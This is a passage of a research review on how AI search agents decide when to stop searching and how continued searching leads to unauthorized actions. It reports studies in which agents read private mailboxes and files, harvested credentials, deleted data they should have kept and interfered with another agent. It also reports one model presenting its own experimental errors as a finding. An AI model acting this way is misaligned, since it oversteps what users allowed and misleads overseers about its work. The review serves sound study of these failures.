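The most accurate agent searched least, and the least accurate searched most. Depending on the agent, 77.5–93.6% of search steps added no new evidence, where a step is one search plus any documents the agent opened before the next search. In their first five steps, the agents found roughly half of the evidence they would gather by about the 25th.

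Most of these empty searches may not have been mistakes. Runs that ended in a wrong answer were 1.9–2.9 times as long as runs that ended in a right one, and in 48–64% of the wrong runs, the agent never found a document that contained the answer. Liu, Zhu and colleagues consider it rational to keep looking in that situation. The agents' queries weren't finding the right documents, so better queries would have helped more than stopping earlier.

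Better evidence of over-search is that after an agent had retrieved a document containing the answer, 57.9–74.0% of its subsequent search steps added nothing new. Some of these may have been reasonable checks, but they could also use up context the agent needed to answer. Tongyi DeepResearch failed to answer 38% of the questions, mostly because search results had filled its context window, and in many of those runs it had already retrieved a document with the answer.

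A cap on searches would have prevented some of this waste but also lost some correct answers. Liu, Zhu and colleagues estimate that stopping every run after 20 search steps would have preserved 86–92% of each agent's correct answers, assuming that stopping early didn't otherwise change what the agent said. The other 8–14% depended on evidence that the agent found after step 20.

Training may partly explain why agents keep searching after they have enough evidence. In *SAAS* (2026), such searches rose to about half of all searches during training that rewarded a model for correct final answers.

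### Stopping too soon

Under-search is harder to measure than over-search. Researchers can show that a search was unnecessary by removing it and checking whether the answer stays the same, but they can't show that an agent stopped too soon without knowing what it would have found if it had continued.

Researchers can test how well agents judge search effort by using questions whose answers the researchers already know. FutureSearch's *Deep Research* (2025) describes testing two commercial research agents on tricky web questions of this kind. One question asked for the original source of a claim, attributed to data from a site called CyberSeek, that the United States needed over 200,000 more cybersecurity workers. OpenAI's Deep Research tried to read an interactive map on the site and failed. It came across a mention of job postings data from Lightcast, the correct answer, but didn't follow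 it up, and gave the claim itself as the original source. Perplexity's Deep Research kept searching and found Lightcast.

On another question, about excess deaths in the United Kingdom, Perplexity's agent ran variants of the same query six times and kept finding the same four or five sources. Any of them could have led it to the interactive chart or dataset with the figure, but it never managed to read either. OpenAI's agent considered checking posts by the data's authors but didn't. These are individual examples from February 2025, and both products are now old.

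Later research suggests that stopping too soon is common. The SeekBench study found that search agents trained with reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs, according to *DoGBench* (2026), a test of agents that write user documentation. Another study, CaRT, found that models may decide when to stop based on something superficial, such as the number of turns, instead of whether they have found the decisive fact. *DoGBench* reports similar patterns in its own agents' trajectories.

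Newer models can also stop too soon. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tested six of them on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees. They may have fallen short for other reasons, but in an earlier round of the same tests, one model does appear to have stopped too soon. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. It might have discovered its mistake if it had checked why a few of the runs were empty.

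Agents can also stop too soon when a task calls for exhaustive search, as some did in the *MExAS* tests.

### Why one wrong stop matters so much

An agent would sometimes stop too soon even if it had no preference for stopping, because it decides after every result whether to continue, and one wrong decision to stop ends the run. Only the user or the harness can then correct the mistake, by restarting the agent. An agent that wrongly continues makes an unnecessary search but can still stop after the next result.

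These mistakes add up quickly on long tasks. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, and at each one the agent has a 2% chance of wrongly deciding that it has finished. If the errors are independent, the agent will stop too soon in about 64% of runs (1 − 0.98^50). On a three-step task, it would do so in about 6% of runs. To complete the 50-step task in 90% of runs, it would have to reduce its error rate to about 0.2% per step.

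Now suppose the agent also has a 2% chance of wrongly continuing each time it decides whether to stop after finishing the necessary searches. It then makes about 0.02 unnecessary searches per task on average. So an agent that is equally likely to make either error at each decision will often under-search on long tasks and hardly ever over-search.

Random error can therefore explain much premature stopping, but it can't explain the long runs of useless searches that Liu, Zhu and colleagues recorded. Those must have another cause, such as the agent not recognizing when it has enough evidence, or continuing to query a source after judging its results useless.

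The calculation is also simpler than real runs. An agent that has misunderstood its task will probably make the same error again, and a false stop is more likely after a plausible but wrong answer than after an empty result. Training that rewards short runs might also give an agent a preference for stopping, which would make it stop too soon more often than random error alone would predict. An agent can stop one step late and lose very little, but it can't undo what it did in that step, as when the office assistant opens the colleague's mailbox and reads his messages before deciding that the draft was good enough.

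### Why average search length can't show calibration

One model can over-search on some tasks and under-search on others. On a short question with no answer, it may keep looking because no result settles the matter. On a long task, it has many chances to stop by mistake, and a partial result can look complete. Stopping after a fixed number of searches can also cause both errors. An agent that always stops after ten searches makes eight too many on a question that needs two and eight too few on a question that needs eighteen, even though its average across the two matches the average number needed.

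An agent can make both errors in a single run. *CARE-PO* (2026) classes some tool calls as redundant because they pursue side issues after the agent has already found a useful clue. Perplexity's agent did something similar with the excess deaths, searching too much overall but too little in the place where the figure was. Making fewer searches wouldn't have helped it find the dataset.

The right average number of tool calls also depends on the questions. GLM 5.1 made about 22 tool calls per question on BrowseComp-Plus, and about 65 when Liu, Zhu and colleagues gave it similar questions to research on the open web. Those two figures alone don't show whether the agent searched more wastefully or the task was harder.

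Comparing agents on the same question removes that difficulty, but the number of searches is still hard to interpret. When agents disagreed on a BrowseComp-Plus question, the ones that got it right had made 14 fewer searches on average. Liu, Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent often searches for a long time because it is failing, so stopping sooner wouldn't necessarily have helped the others.

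In one example, GLM 5.1 correctly identified the person a question was about after 37 searches, while Kimi K2.6 made 90 and ran out of budget. In another, the agents had to name a bird from clues about a region, which was Idaho. Kimi K2.6 checked one state after another and found the answer in 37 searches. GLM 5.1 made 38 searches, but it misread a clue, settled on Uttarakhand in India, explained away the clues that didn't fit and named a Himalayan bird.

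## Why agents keep searching after judging the results useless

An agent may keep querying a broken source because it hasn't noticed that the results are useless, because it has noticed but expects the next query to work, or because it fails to act on what it noticed. These problems need different fixes, but they look the same in a count of searches. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues built an experiment to tell them apart. The agents they tested nearly always recognized useless results, but most of them hardly ever stopped because of it.

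### An experiment with failing sources

The questions came from the HotpotQA collection. Each had its own knowledge base of ten paragraphs, and answering it required facts from two of them. An agent could take up to eight actions, including its final answer. Its basic instructions did not include this limit or the rule that an unanswered question counted as wrong.

To make a source fail, the researchers replaced a search result with a paragraph from another question's knowledge base. The agent saw ordinary text and no error message, as it might with a stale search index. They tested six conditions. The source always worked in one and never worked in another. In three others, it failed for the first one, two or three results and then worked. In the last, it worked for two results and then failed for good. An agent that gives up at the first failure won't do well in all six, and neither will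 one that never gives up. The success rates below are averages over all six conditions unless the text names a specific condition.

The researchers recorded the agent's judgments, beliefs and actions separately. After each result, they asked the agent whether the result was useful or useless. They asked this in a separate copy of the conversation, as they did with the questions about its chances of success, so the answer couldn't affect what the agent did next.

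The study covered seven agents. Four ran on open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B). The other three were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Search-R1, a search agent trained with reinforcement learning.

### What the agents judged and what they did

Every agent whose judgments the researchers recorded called a failing source's results useless 97–100% of the time. Most of them could also recognize useful results. Claude Haiku 4.5 and three of the open models called a paragraph with the necessary facts useful 77–98% of the time when they first retrieved it, and Qwen2.5-7B did so 57% of the time.

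After judging the results useless five times in a row, five of the seven agents answered on at most 7% of questions. Qwen3-8B answered 1 of 292, and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1 of 284. When the harness made Claude Haiku 4.5 answer at that point, it got 114 of the 284 right (40%). The source had returned nothing useful on any of these questions, so the model must have known or guessed the answers.

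Excessive optimism about later searches can't explain why all three of the smaller open models the researchers checked kept searching. Qwen3-8B did overestimate its chances of success if it kept searching. But Qwen2.5-7B overestimated its chances if it answered immediately, which should have made it stop sooner. Llama-3.1-8B's own estimates favored answering at 595 points, but it answered at only 32 of them.

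The extra searches did not improve accuracy. When these three models had to answer immediately after judging their results useless five times, they were correct 15–17% of the time. When they were free to keep searching, they made two or three more tool calls and were correct at most 7% of the time.

### Comparing runs at the same step

Success rates can't show what makes an agent stop searching. An agent that answers only when it reaches its action limit may be right as often as one that stops after five useless results. But doubling the limit would make the first agent search for twice as long, even if the results were useless.

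Checking whether agents answer more often after a long run of failures is a weak test of whether they respond to those failures. If a source fails from the start, the run of failures grows with each step, so an agent that always stops at a fixed step seems to respond to them. Zhang, Wan and colleagues had planned to use a measure of this kind, but a simulated agent that always stopped at the sixth action scored +0.5 on it. They replaced it with a time-matched contrast, which compares runs at the same step.

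Suppose the office assistant has searched the shared folder five times in each of two runs.

| Search | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | useless | useless |
| 2 | useless | useful (the unsigned draft) |
| 3 | useless | useless |
| 4 | useless | useless |
| 5 | useless | useless |

The assistant has used the same number of actions in both runs, and its latest result was useless in both. But run A has had five failures in a row and run B only three, so an assistant that keeps track of failures should be more likely to stop in run A.

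Suppose there are 100 runs of each kind. If the assistant stops in 60 runs like A and 20 like B, the contrast is 0.60 − 0.20 = +0.40. If it always stops after five results, the contrast is 1 − 1 = 0. If it tends to stop once it has something to report, it might stop in 10 runs like A and 50 like B, and the contrast is 0.10 − 0.50 = −0.40.

The full measure, Δ, makes this comparison after three, four, five and six results and takes a weighted average:

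Δ = Σ wₜ(aₜ − bₜ) / Σ wₜ

Here aₜ is the share of runs like A in which the agent answers after t results, and bₜ is the same share for runs like B. The weight wₜ is mn/(m + n), where m and n are the numbers of runs like A and like B at that step, so steps with many runs of both kinds count most. The measure excludes the last action because any agent has a reason to answer then.

Without help, all four open models had a negative Δ, between −0.02 and −0.11. This could mean that they sensibly answered once they had found something useful, so the researchers estimated the effect of failures separately from that of earlier useful results. For the three smaller models, each additional judgment that results were useless lowered the chance of answering by 1 to 2 percentage points, so repeated failures did not make them stop searching.

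Δ would also fail to detect an agent that waits for seven useless results before it answers. With only eight actions, that agent can't reach its threshold before the last one, so its Δ is zero. But when the researchers allowed sixteen actions on a source that never worked, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 16 of 300 questions and Qwen3-8B only 13. So for at least these two models, a threshold a few failures higher doesn't explain why they kept searching.

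### Telling the agents more

The agents may have lacked some information, so Zhang, Wan and colleagues tried supplying it. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly, with Δ in parentheses. The last two rows give the results when the harness, rather than the agent, controlled when to stop searching.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
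| No help | 19.2 (−0.11) | 26.3 (−0.02) | 44.8 (−0.06) | 50.9 (−0.07) |
| Permission to answer from memory | 21.3 (−0.16) | 26.9 (−0.19) | 42.3 (−0.32) | 51.7 (+0.01) |
| Stated budget | 32.8 (−0.18) | 31.2 (−0.10) | 46.4 (−0.20) | 58.1 (0.00) |
| Stated budget and price per call | 32.6 (−0.18) | 31.7 (−0.17) | 45.8 (−0.19) | 57.5 (+0.09) |
| Stated stopping rule | 20.6 (−0.31) | 26.7 (+0.09) | 43.9 (−0.18) | 52.6 (+0.08) |
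| Visible running count | 36.0 (−0.24) | 26.6 (−0.14) | 42.6 (−0.15) | not run |
| Enforced rule | 23.7 (+0.33) | 32.8 (+0.37) | 47.4 (+0.33) | 57.2 (+0.33) |
| Stated budget and enforced rule | 37.5 (+0.21) | 33.7 (+0.27) | 47.8 (+0.20) | 57.8 (+0.19) |

Letting the models answer from memory hardly changed the success of Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen3-8B stopped earlier, but often too early. When the source would have recovered after three failures, Qwen3-8B answered 55% of questions before seeing any real results.

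Stating the budget helped more. The researchers told the agents that they had eight actions and that an unanswered question counted as wrong, and showed them how many actions were left. Success rose for all four models, but the three smaller ones mostly waited until the deadline to answer. When the source never worked, 51–79% of their answers came on the last action. When the researchers doubled the budget to sixteen actions, the median answer from these models moved from the eighth action to the sixteenth. They made about twice as many calls to the failing source and got no more questions right. Qwen3-32B stopped earlier, around the sixth action, but it also made 46% more calls with the doubled budget, for no gain.

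The researchers then gave one point for a correct answer and deducted 0.05 points for each call. The smaller models still answered at the deadline. Claude Haiku 4.5, tested on 200 questions, answered nearly all of them when the source never worked. Its overall success rate was 66.3%, compared with 61.1% under the enforced rule on the same questions. Part of this lead comes from fixes to formatting problems that had affected the earlier runs. The deduction made Claude Haiku 4.5 stop in time, but it stopped no more often after a longer failure than after a shorter one at the same step.

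The agents were instructed to stop searching after five useless results in a row and answer from their own knowledge, but this only partly worked. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the rule to some extent, while the other two models answered early regardless of how they had judged the results. All five did worse than when the harness enforced the same rule.

The researchers wrote each judgment and the current number of consecutive failures into the conversation, in case the agents were losing count. They also asked the agents to weigh continuing to search against answering now. The three smaller models still didn't base their decision to stop on the count. Qwen2.5-7B got many more questions right, but only because it answered earlier in general.

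An agent might also stay with a broken source because it has nowhere else to look. The researchers therefore added a slower backup search that always worked. When the main search never worked, Qwen3-32B switched to the backup by its fourth action on 95% of questions, while Llama-3.1-8B did so on 17%. Llama-3.1-8B answered 5% of questions correctly, compared with 50% when the main search worked. Its accuracy rose to 22% when the harness disabled the main search after five judgments that the results were useless.

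### Letting the harness enforce the rule

Under the enforced rule, the harness counts how many times in a row the agent judges its search results useless, and after five it allows the agent only to answer. This raised success by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. Doubling the budget no longer delayed the answer, and Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B still typically answered at their sixth action. The rule makes Δ positive by design, so the rise in success is better evidence for the rule.

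The agents' judgments account for only part of that rise. The researchers also ran the rule on a signal that marked results useless as often as the agent did, but at random steps. The real judgments did 1.1 to 2.9 points better, but for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the random signal alone produced more than half of the gain. A simple program that checked whether a result shared enough words with the question did about as well as the agents' judgments. Much of the benefit seems to come from making an agent answer before it runs out of actions.

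Asking for a judgment after every result adds three to five short model calls per question. The harness can avoid most of these by looking for the judgment in the agent's reasoning. With this method, success rates stayed within about one point of those under the original rule for Llama-3.1-8B and both Qwen3 models. It didn't work for Qwen2.5-7B, which rarely writes its judgment down.

A limit of five failures suited these sources because they recovered after three failures at most. When the researchers made a source recover after five, the harness stopped the agent just before the source began to work, and Qwen3-8B's success rate fell from 41% to 20%. The right limit depends on how likely a source is to recover, just as it depended on the chance that a source was broken in the earlier Bayesian calculation.

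Making an agent answer is also risky when it has no basis for an answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 was wrong on 170 of the 284 questions where the rule made it answer. The test scored a wrong answer the same as no answer, but a manager who acts on a wrong renewal date may be worse off than one who knows the search failed. The office assistant also can't answer questions about a private contract from memory, so the harness for such an agent should end the search of the folder and let the agent report what it couldn't find.

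### Fresh questions and other agents

Zhang, Wan and colleagues defined Δ after seeing some of their results, so they tested it again on 300 new questions. They wrote down nineteen predictions in advance, though not in a public registry, and all of them held. The unaided smaller models answered at most 3% of questions after judging results useless five times, and the enforced rule raised the four open models' success rates by 3.0 to 6.1 points.

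The pattern also held for FEVER, a task in which the agent decides whether evidence supports or refutes a claim. The researchers tested the smaller models on 292 claims using the same rule. When the rule was not enforced, the models again answered at most 3% of the time after judging results useless five times. Enforcing it raised success by 12.9 to 20.1 points. The gain was larger here partly because a random guess is right half the time.

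Qwen3-32B answered much more often with a reasoning mode, in which the model thinks at length before acting. When the source never worked, it answered 97% of questions, up from 11% without the mode. Its average success over four conditions rose from 46% to 54%. But when the source would have recovered after two failures, it answered 47% of questions before seeing a real result. Its Δ was close to zero, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

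Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent that, without help, based its decision to stop partly on the evidence. The researchers hadn't saved most of its judgments, so they compared how often it answered at the same step under two kinds of failure. It was 12 percentage points more likely to answer when a source had failed from the start than when it had failed from the third result. Even so, the unaided agent ran out of actions on 29 of the 65 questions where the enforced rule stepped in because a source never worked. The rule raised the agent's success on such a source from 40% to 51%. The average gain across all six conditions was 2.2 points, which could be chance in a test of 100 questions.

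Search-R1 was trained on search tasks, including HotpotQA questions, but it didn't learn to use the evidence to decide when to stop. When the source never worked, it answered after one or two searches on 27% of questions and searched until it ran out of actions on 45%. At a given step, it was no more likely to answer after a longer run of failed searches than after a shorter one. It also judged 89% of real results useless, so its judgments are little help in explaining why it stopped.

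### Harder failures and stronger models

In a harder test, the failing source returned paragraphs that were on the right topic, rather than an unrelated one, but didn't help with the answer. The four open models called these useless 84–97% of the time. After five such judgments, they answered on only 2–23% of questions, though this was more often than before. The enforced rule again raised success. In another test, the agents received the right pages with the necessary sentences removed. The rule still helped, but stating the budget helped more.

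The knowledge bases were also very small. An agent searching ten paragraphs soon runs out of new ones, but a better query in a large archive may find documents the agent hasn't seen. Five useless results are therefore less reason to give up on a large archive than on one of these knowledge bases.

Most of the detailed tests used fairly small models. The researchers used Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6-sol to label judgments, but tested neither as a search agent. Stronger models may be better at following a stopping rule from instructions alone. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) gave agents several interchangeable groups of tools and silently changed which group worked. In one version of the instructions, Ye told them to reuse the last tool that had succeeded and to switch groups after a failure. Ye's accuracy score is high only if an agent calls tools from the working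 group after every change. With these instructions, GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74, but two weaker models hardly improved.

This was easier than giving up on a search engine that fails silently, because Ye's tools reported their failures and the agent had to react to a single failure instead of keeping count. GPT-5.5 had also completed most of its tasks without the instructions, because it usually called the working tools along with the others. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that capable models will ignore a stated rule as the smaller models did.

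Reminders during a run can also change what agents do. Yang, Liu and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, monitored coding agents as they tried to fix bugs and sent them a message when they seemed stuck in an unproductive approach. In one example, an agent ran the same search three times, received a reminder and started running tests instead. Depending on the model and the kind of message, agents made a substantive change after 61.6–90.9% of correctly triggered messages, though some might have changed course anyway. The messages barely changed the share of bugs fixed, so agents that left a bad approach didn't usually find a better one.

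### Distorted judgment as another explanation

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Inertia to Objectivity* that the same behavior comes instead from inertia bias, in which an agent becomes less objective about search results when it wrote the query itself.

To test this, they collected 245 cases in which the summaries of search results were plainly irrelevant, so the right step was to search again instead of opening a page. Each model saw every case twice. In one version the conversation showed that the model had made the search, and in the other the same results appeared as outside information. All six general-purpose models chose correctly more often in the second version, by 14 to 39 percentage points. GPT-4.1 went from 20% to 59%. When a model was right in only one version, it was the second one 92% of the time.

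These results show that a model's own search history affects its next step. The history may not distort the model's judgment of the results, though, because the researchers scored only which action it chose. In 209 other cases, where opening a page was the right step, the models did better when the search was their own. A general tendency to open pages after searching would explain both findings. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also report that models often open pages they have already recognized as irrelevant.

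In the experiment with failing sources, the agents also judged the results of their own queries, and they were nearly always right. So distorted judgment can't be the main reason they kept searching there. It might matter more when results look relevant at first glance, since some models made more mistakes about on-topic paragraphs. Asking the agents for a judgment as well as an action in both versions of the inertia test would help settle this.

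### The same gap in other decisions

Language models also fail to act on what they know in simpler tasks. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), models choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. A model may correctly work out that it should try an unfamiliar option, then choose the best one it has already tried. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) scores models separately on knowing and acting in tool use. On one set of single-step tasks, GPT-5 scored 100% for knowing and 71% for acting, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 in thinking mode scored 94% and 4%. On some multi-step tasks, however, GPT-4o scored higher for acting (65%) than for knowing (5%).

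Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, looked for the gap inside four small models. They counted a tool as necessary for a question if the model failed at least once in ten attempts without it. By that standard, the models called an unnecessary tool or failed to call a necessary one on 26.5–54.0% of arithmetic questions and 30.8–41.8% of factual ones.

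The researchers then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's internal activity whether it needed a tool. In the two models whose errors they traced, the probe was usually right when the model chose wrongly. The information was therefore present in the model, though this doesn't prove that the model was using it as a belief. In the layers just before the model produces its next word, the signal for needing a tool was almost unrelated to the signal for calling one. This may partly explain why a correct judgment so often fails to change what a model does.

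Taking the decision away from the model helped, as it did with the enforced stopping rule. When Cheng and colleagues used the probe to decide whether two of the models would call a tool or answer without one, wrong choices fell by 35–77%.

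## How searching further leads to unauthorized actions and other side effects

An agent that keeps searching can exceed its authorization scope by reading more than the task needs or by working around an obstacle. Suppose the office assistant has found the signed contract but also opens the colleague's mailbox to add background about the negotiations, which the manager didn't ask for. Or suppose the archive rejects the assistant's login, and the assistant finds another way in instead of reporting that it couldn't search the archive. In both cases, it has exceeded its authorization.

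These problems probably need different remedies. An agent can read too widely at any point in a run, but it has no reason to look for a workaround until a permitted source fails.

### Reading more than the task needs

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that exceed their authorization while pursuing a user's goal, without anyone telling them to. Its Authorization Drift Benchmark has 648 tasks in seven areas, such as finance and office work. Each task can be completed in a permitted way that takes some effort, but also has a tempting shortcut that the agent isn't authorized to take. In one example, a user asks for a follow-up email, and the contact record in the prompt contains everything the agent needs. Some agents also look through private customer records and search a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

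Details in the results of permitted tool calls can lead an agent to take unauthorized actions. In one task, the agent had to set up a scheduling poll, check the votes and close it. The tool that created the poll also returned the number of polls the user had created before, which might lead an agent to look at those too. Ten models each did this task four times. They did something unauthorized in 19 of the 40 runs, most often looking up the voters' profiles.

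Cao and colleagues tested 13 models and recorded 25,207 trajectories. The table shows the results with a minimal harness, but some of the trajectories used more elaborate ones.

| Models | Tasks completed (%) | Runs with an unauthorized action (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five Qwen models | 90–93 | 43–61 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 and three Mistral models | 71–83 | 24–39 |
| Three Llama models | 27–63 | 3–17 |

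The more capable models overstepped more often. The weakest ones may have overstepped less partly because they did so little. Llama-4-Maverick overstepped in 3% of runs and completed only 27% of the tasks.

The tasks rarely forced agents to overstep. On 86% of them, at least one run across eight models completed the task without an unauthorized action. On another 8%, no run completed the task at all, which leaves about 5% that agents completed only by overstepping. Models that completed about the same share of tasks also differed in how often they overstepped. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B both completed about 92% of tasks, but Qwen3.5 overstepped in 43% of runs and Qwen3.6 in 61%. However, when a person checked 20 of the tasks, only 14 met the researchers' standard for a workable permitted path.

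Cao and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test, which can't show how often agents overstep in ordinary use. They designed every task to contain a temptation. Their automatic check approved a task only if agents gave in to the temptation in at least two of eight trial runs, and tasks that kept failing the check went to a human reviewer.

### Why a cap on steps would miss much of it

The most common problem for every model was accessing data without authorization, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 did on 54% of tasks. The three other problems each occurred on 16–20% of its tasks: using a tool for something the user hadn't permitted, extending the task to other people or records, and continuing after the task was over, for example by scheduling a follow-up.

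Agents also tended to collect the data early, mostly between 20% and 50% of the way through a run. They tended to extend the task later, at around 60–80%, and to misuse tools later still. A cap on steps can prevent some of the late problems, but a cap low enough to prevent the early ones would often stop the agent before it finishes the task.

For example, suppose there is a 30% chance that the office assistant reads the mailbox during its first five calls, and a 0.5% chance on each call after that. The chance that it reads the mailbox within 50 calls is 1 − 0.7 × 0.995^45, or about 44%. A cap of 20 calls lowers this to 35%, and even a cap of five leaves it at 30%, whereas withholding access to the mailbox lowers it to zero.

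Cao and colleagues suggest limiting how much context an agent can gather early in a run and checking later whether the task is already complete. They also found that an agent can appear safer only because it gets less done. A harness that made the agent plan first and then carry out the plan reduced Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's rate of overstepping from 61% to 8%. But among the runs without overstepping, the task completion rate fell from 94% to 23%.

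### Sensitive reads and deletions

A test for side effects has to specify when reading data counts as one. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call an action overeager if the user hasn't authorized it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads from a place the test lists as sensitive, such as login keys or the user's command history. Under this definition, reading an unrelated but harmless file isn't overeager, and reading the colleague's mailbox would count only if the test's designers had listed it.

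The OverEager-Gen method produced 500 scenarios in which a user asks a coding agent for something harmless. The researchers ran about 7,500 trials with four coding agents (Claude Code, OpenHands, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI) and six models.

They also tested a separate set of 76 scenarios, each with two prompts that were identical except that one included a passage stating what the user consented to. With the passage, Claude Code running the model GLM-4.6 never overstepped. Without it, the agent overstepped in 13 of the 76 scenarios (17.1%). With two other models, removing the passage raised the rate from 3.9% to 15.8% for one and 21.1% for the other. A test that spells out the limits in every prompt can therefore make an agent look safe even if it often fails to infer limits that aren't stated.

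The effect was much smaller in the main benchmark, where the wording of the request, the files and the available distractions also varied. Claude Code with GLM-4.6 overstepped in 14.4% of scenarios that gave no hint about limits and 11.8% of those that stated them. That difference of 2.6 points could easily be due to chance. Stating the limits in the prompt may help a lot in some situations, but these results don't support relying on it in general.

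The harness made a larger difference. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, the rate was 1.1% in OpenHands, 5.4% in Codex CLI, 10.4% in Gemini CLI and 27.7% in Claude Code. Completion rates, averaged over the models that all four harnesses ran, were between 70% and 75%, so OpenHands didn't achieve its low rate by completing fewer tasks. Qu, Zhang and colleagues attribute the low rate to OpenHands asking the user before it continues, but they had turned off its confirmation mode for the tests, so the reason isn't entirely clear.

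An overall rate also combines searches that go too far with deletions, which can have quite different causes. The table compares three types of scenario from a repeat of the benchmark, averaged over the models included for each harness. Each type had 25 to 30 scenarios.

| Type of scenario | Claude Code (%) | OpenHands (%) | Codex CLI (%) | Gemini CLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting credentials | 26.7 | 10.0 | 16.7 | 9.3 |
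| Cleaning up too much | 8.0 | 20.0 | 9.3 | 36.0 |
| Destroying data | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 12.8 |

Claude Code was the most likely to collect credentials. Gemini CLI was the least likely to do so but the most likely to delete too much. In one credential scenario, a user asked an agent to deploy a service to a test server. The agent searched the user's command history for a database password, saved it in a settings file and completed the task. The search that let the agent complete the task was also the side effect.

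In one scenario, a user asked an agent to tidy a folder, and the agent deleted an old file that held the only copy of the passwords for a live system. More searching might have prevented this, because the agent could have opened the file or asked about it first. Simply training agents to search less could therefore reduce sensitive reads but increase deletions like this one, and a penalty for side effects would have to count both.

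The researchers scored the runs with fixed rules, which sometimes raised false alarms. When people reviewed a sample of 50 runs, they agreed with the rules on 19 of the 25 flagged runs. The six false alarms all came from a type of scenario that isn't in the table.

### How often agents overstep

Two other benchmarks report that agents overstep in nearly one run in five. One of them, *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), found overeager behavior in 19.51% of 10,000 runs with harmless requests. But its program learned during testing which kinds of scenario most often made each agent overstep, and used those more. It also added small nudges, such as extra text in the prompt, to put the agent under pressure. The 19.51% therefore measures how well the program found weaknesses, and an ordinary user shouldn't expect the same rate.

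The comparison between agents is more useful. *SNARE* paired four harnesses with five models, and rates ranged from 4.8% to 57.2% across the pairs. The harness accounted for 56% of the variation, the model for 21%, and particular combinations of the two for the rest. OpenHands running GLM-5 had the highest rate, even though OpenHands had the lowest rates in the earlier benchmark. So a harness that keeps agents within bounds in one test may not do so with another model or other tasks.

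Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tested newer models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3. They developed 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of agents doing something their users hadn't authorized. In an example of the kind of behavior they study, a user asks which emails she could archive or delete, and the agent deletes some itself. Nothing important is lost, but she had asked only for suggestions.

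Agents did something unauthorized in 19.2% of the 6,864 trajectories. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations of model, reasoning effort and harness. The overall rate is close to the *SNARE* figure by coincidence, since the tasks and definitions differ. The tasks were based on cases in which agents had overstepped, so the rate in everyday work may well be lower.

Overall, agents overstepped about as often at high reasoning effort (19.1%) as at low effort (19.3%). In matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressures in the user's request or the surrounding files led agents to overstep more often (23.5%) than malicious instructions did (17.6%). Defending an agent against attackers is therefore not enough to keep it within its scope.

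Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs in which they asked the user something before finishing, compared with 21.6% of runs in which they didn't. This association remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area. Asking plausibly prevents overstepping, since the simulated user refused any unauthorized action that the agent proposed. The association doesn't prove this, however, because runs in which the agent asks may differ in other ways.

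In one of the trajectories, the agent both over-searched and overstepped. A user asked Gemini 3.8 Flash to find a quarterly target in its workspace. The agent listed the programs running on the computer, searched folders outside its workspace and read a private finance file. It kept exploring until it ran out of steps, and the harness ended the run.

### Finding an option to interfere

Reading too widely can also show an agent actions it could take. In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) had two agents share software systems, as agents in a company might. Each had its own task and a written record of its responsibilities, but the system also allowed it to interfere with the other agent's work. The tool for interfering was always available, but Kanchi varied whether the prompt listed the specific action, whether it stated the benefit, and whether the agents were competing.

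Three models each did 52 runs in every condition. None interfered when the prompt didn't list that action. When the agents were competing and the prompt listed the action and its benefit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in all 52 runs, DeepSeek V3.2 in 48 and GLM-5 in 18. These agents weren't searching for information, but a search result that mentions a specific shortcut and its advantages could have a similar effect. The Authorization Drift Benchmark used milder hints of this kind.

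Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, didn't interfere in any of 100 runs. Their stated reason was usually the harm to the other agent, and much less often the limits of their own assignment. An agent that stays out of others' work only to avoid harming them might still read a file outside its assignment if doing so seems harmless.

Kanchi also tested a program that checked every action against the written assignments and blocked any that fell outside them. In a setting where both agents could finish on time, the other agent missed its deadline without the program in 15 of 40 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 14 of 40 with DeepSeek V3.2. It never missed its deadline with the program in place. An agent could still exaggerate the urgency of its work to get ahead, because the program allowed any action within the agent's assignment.

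### Working around an obstacle

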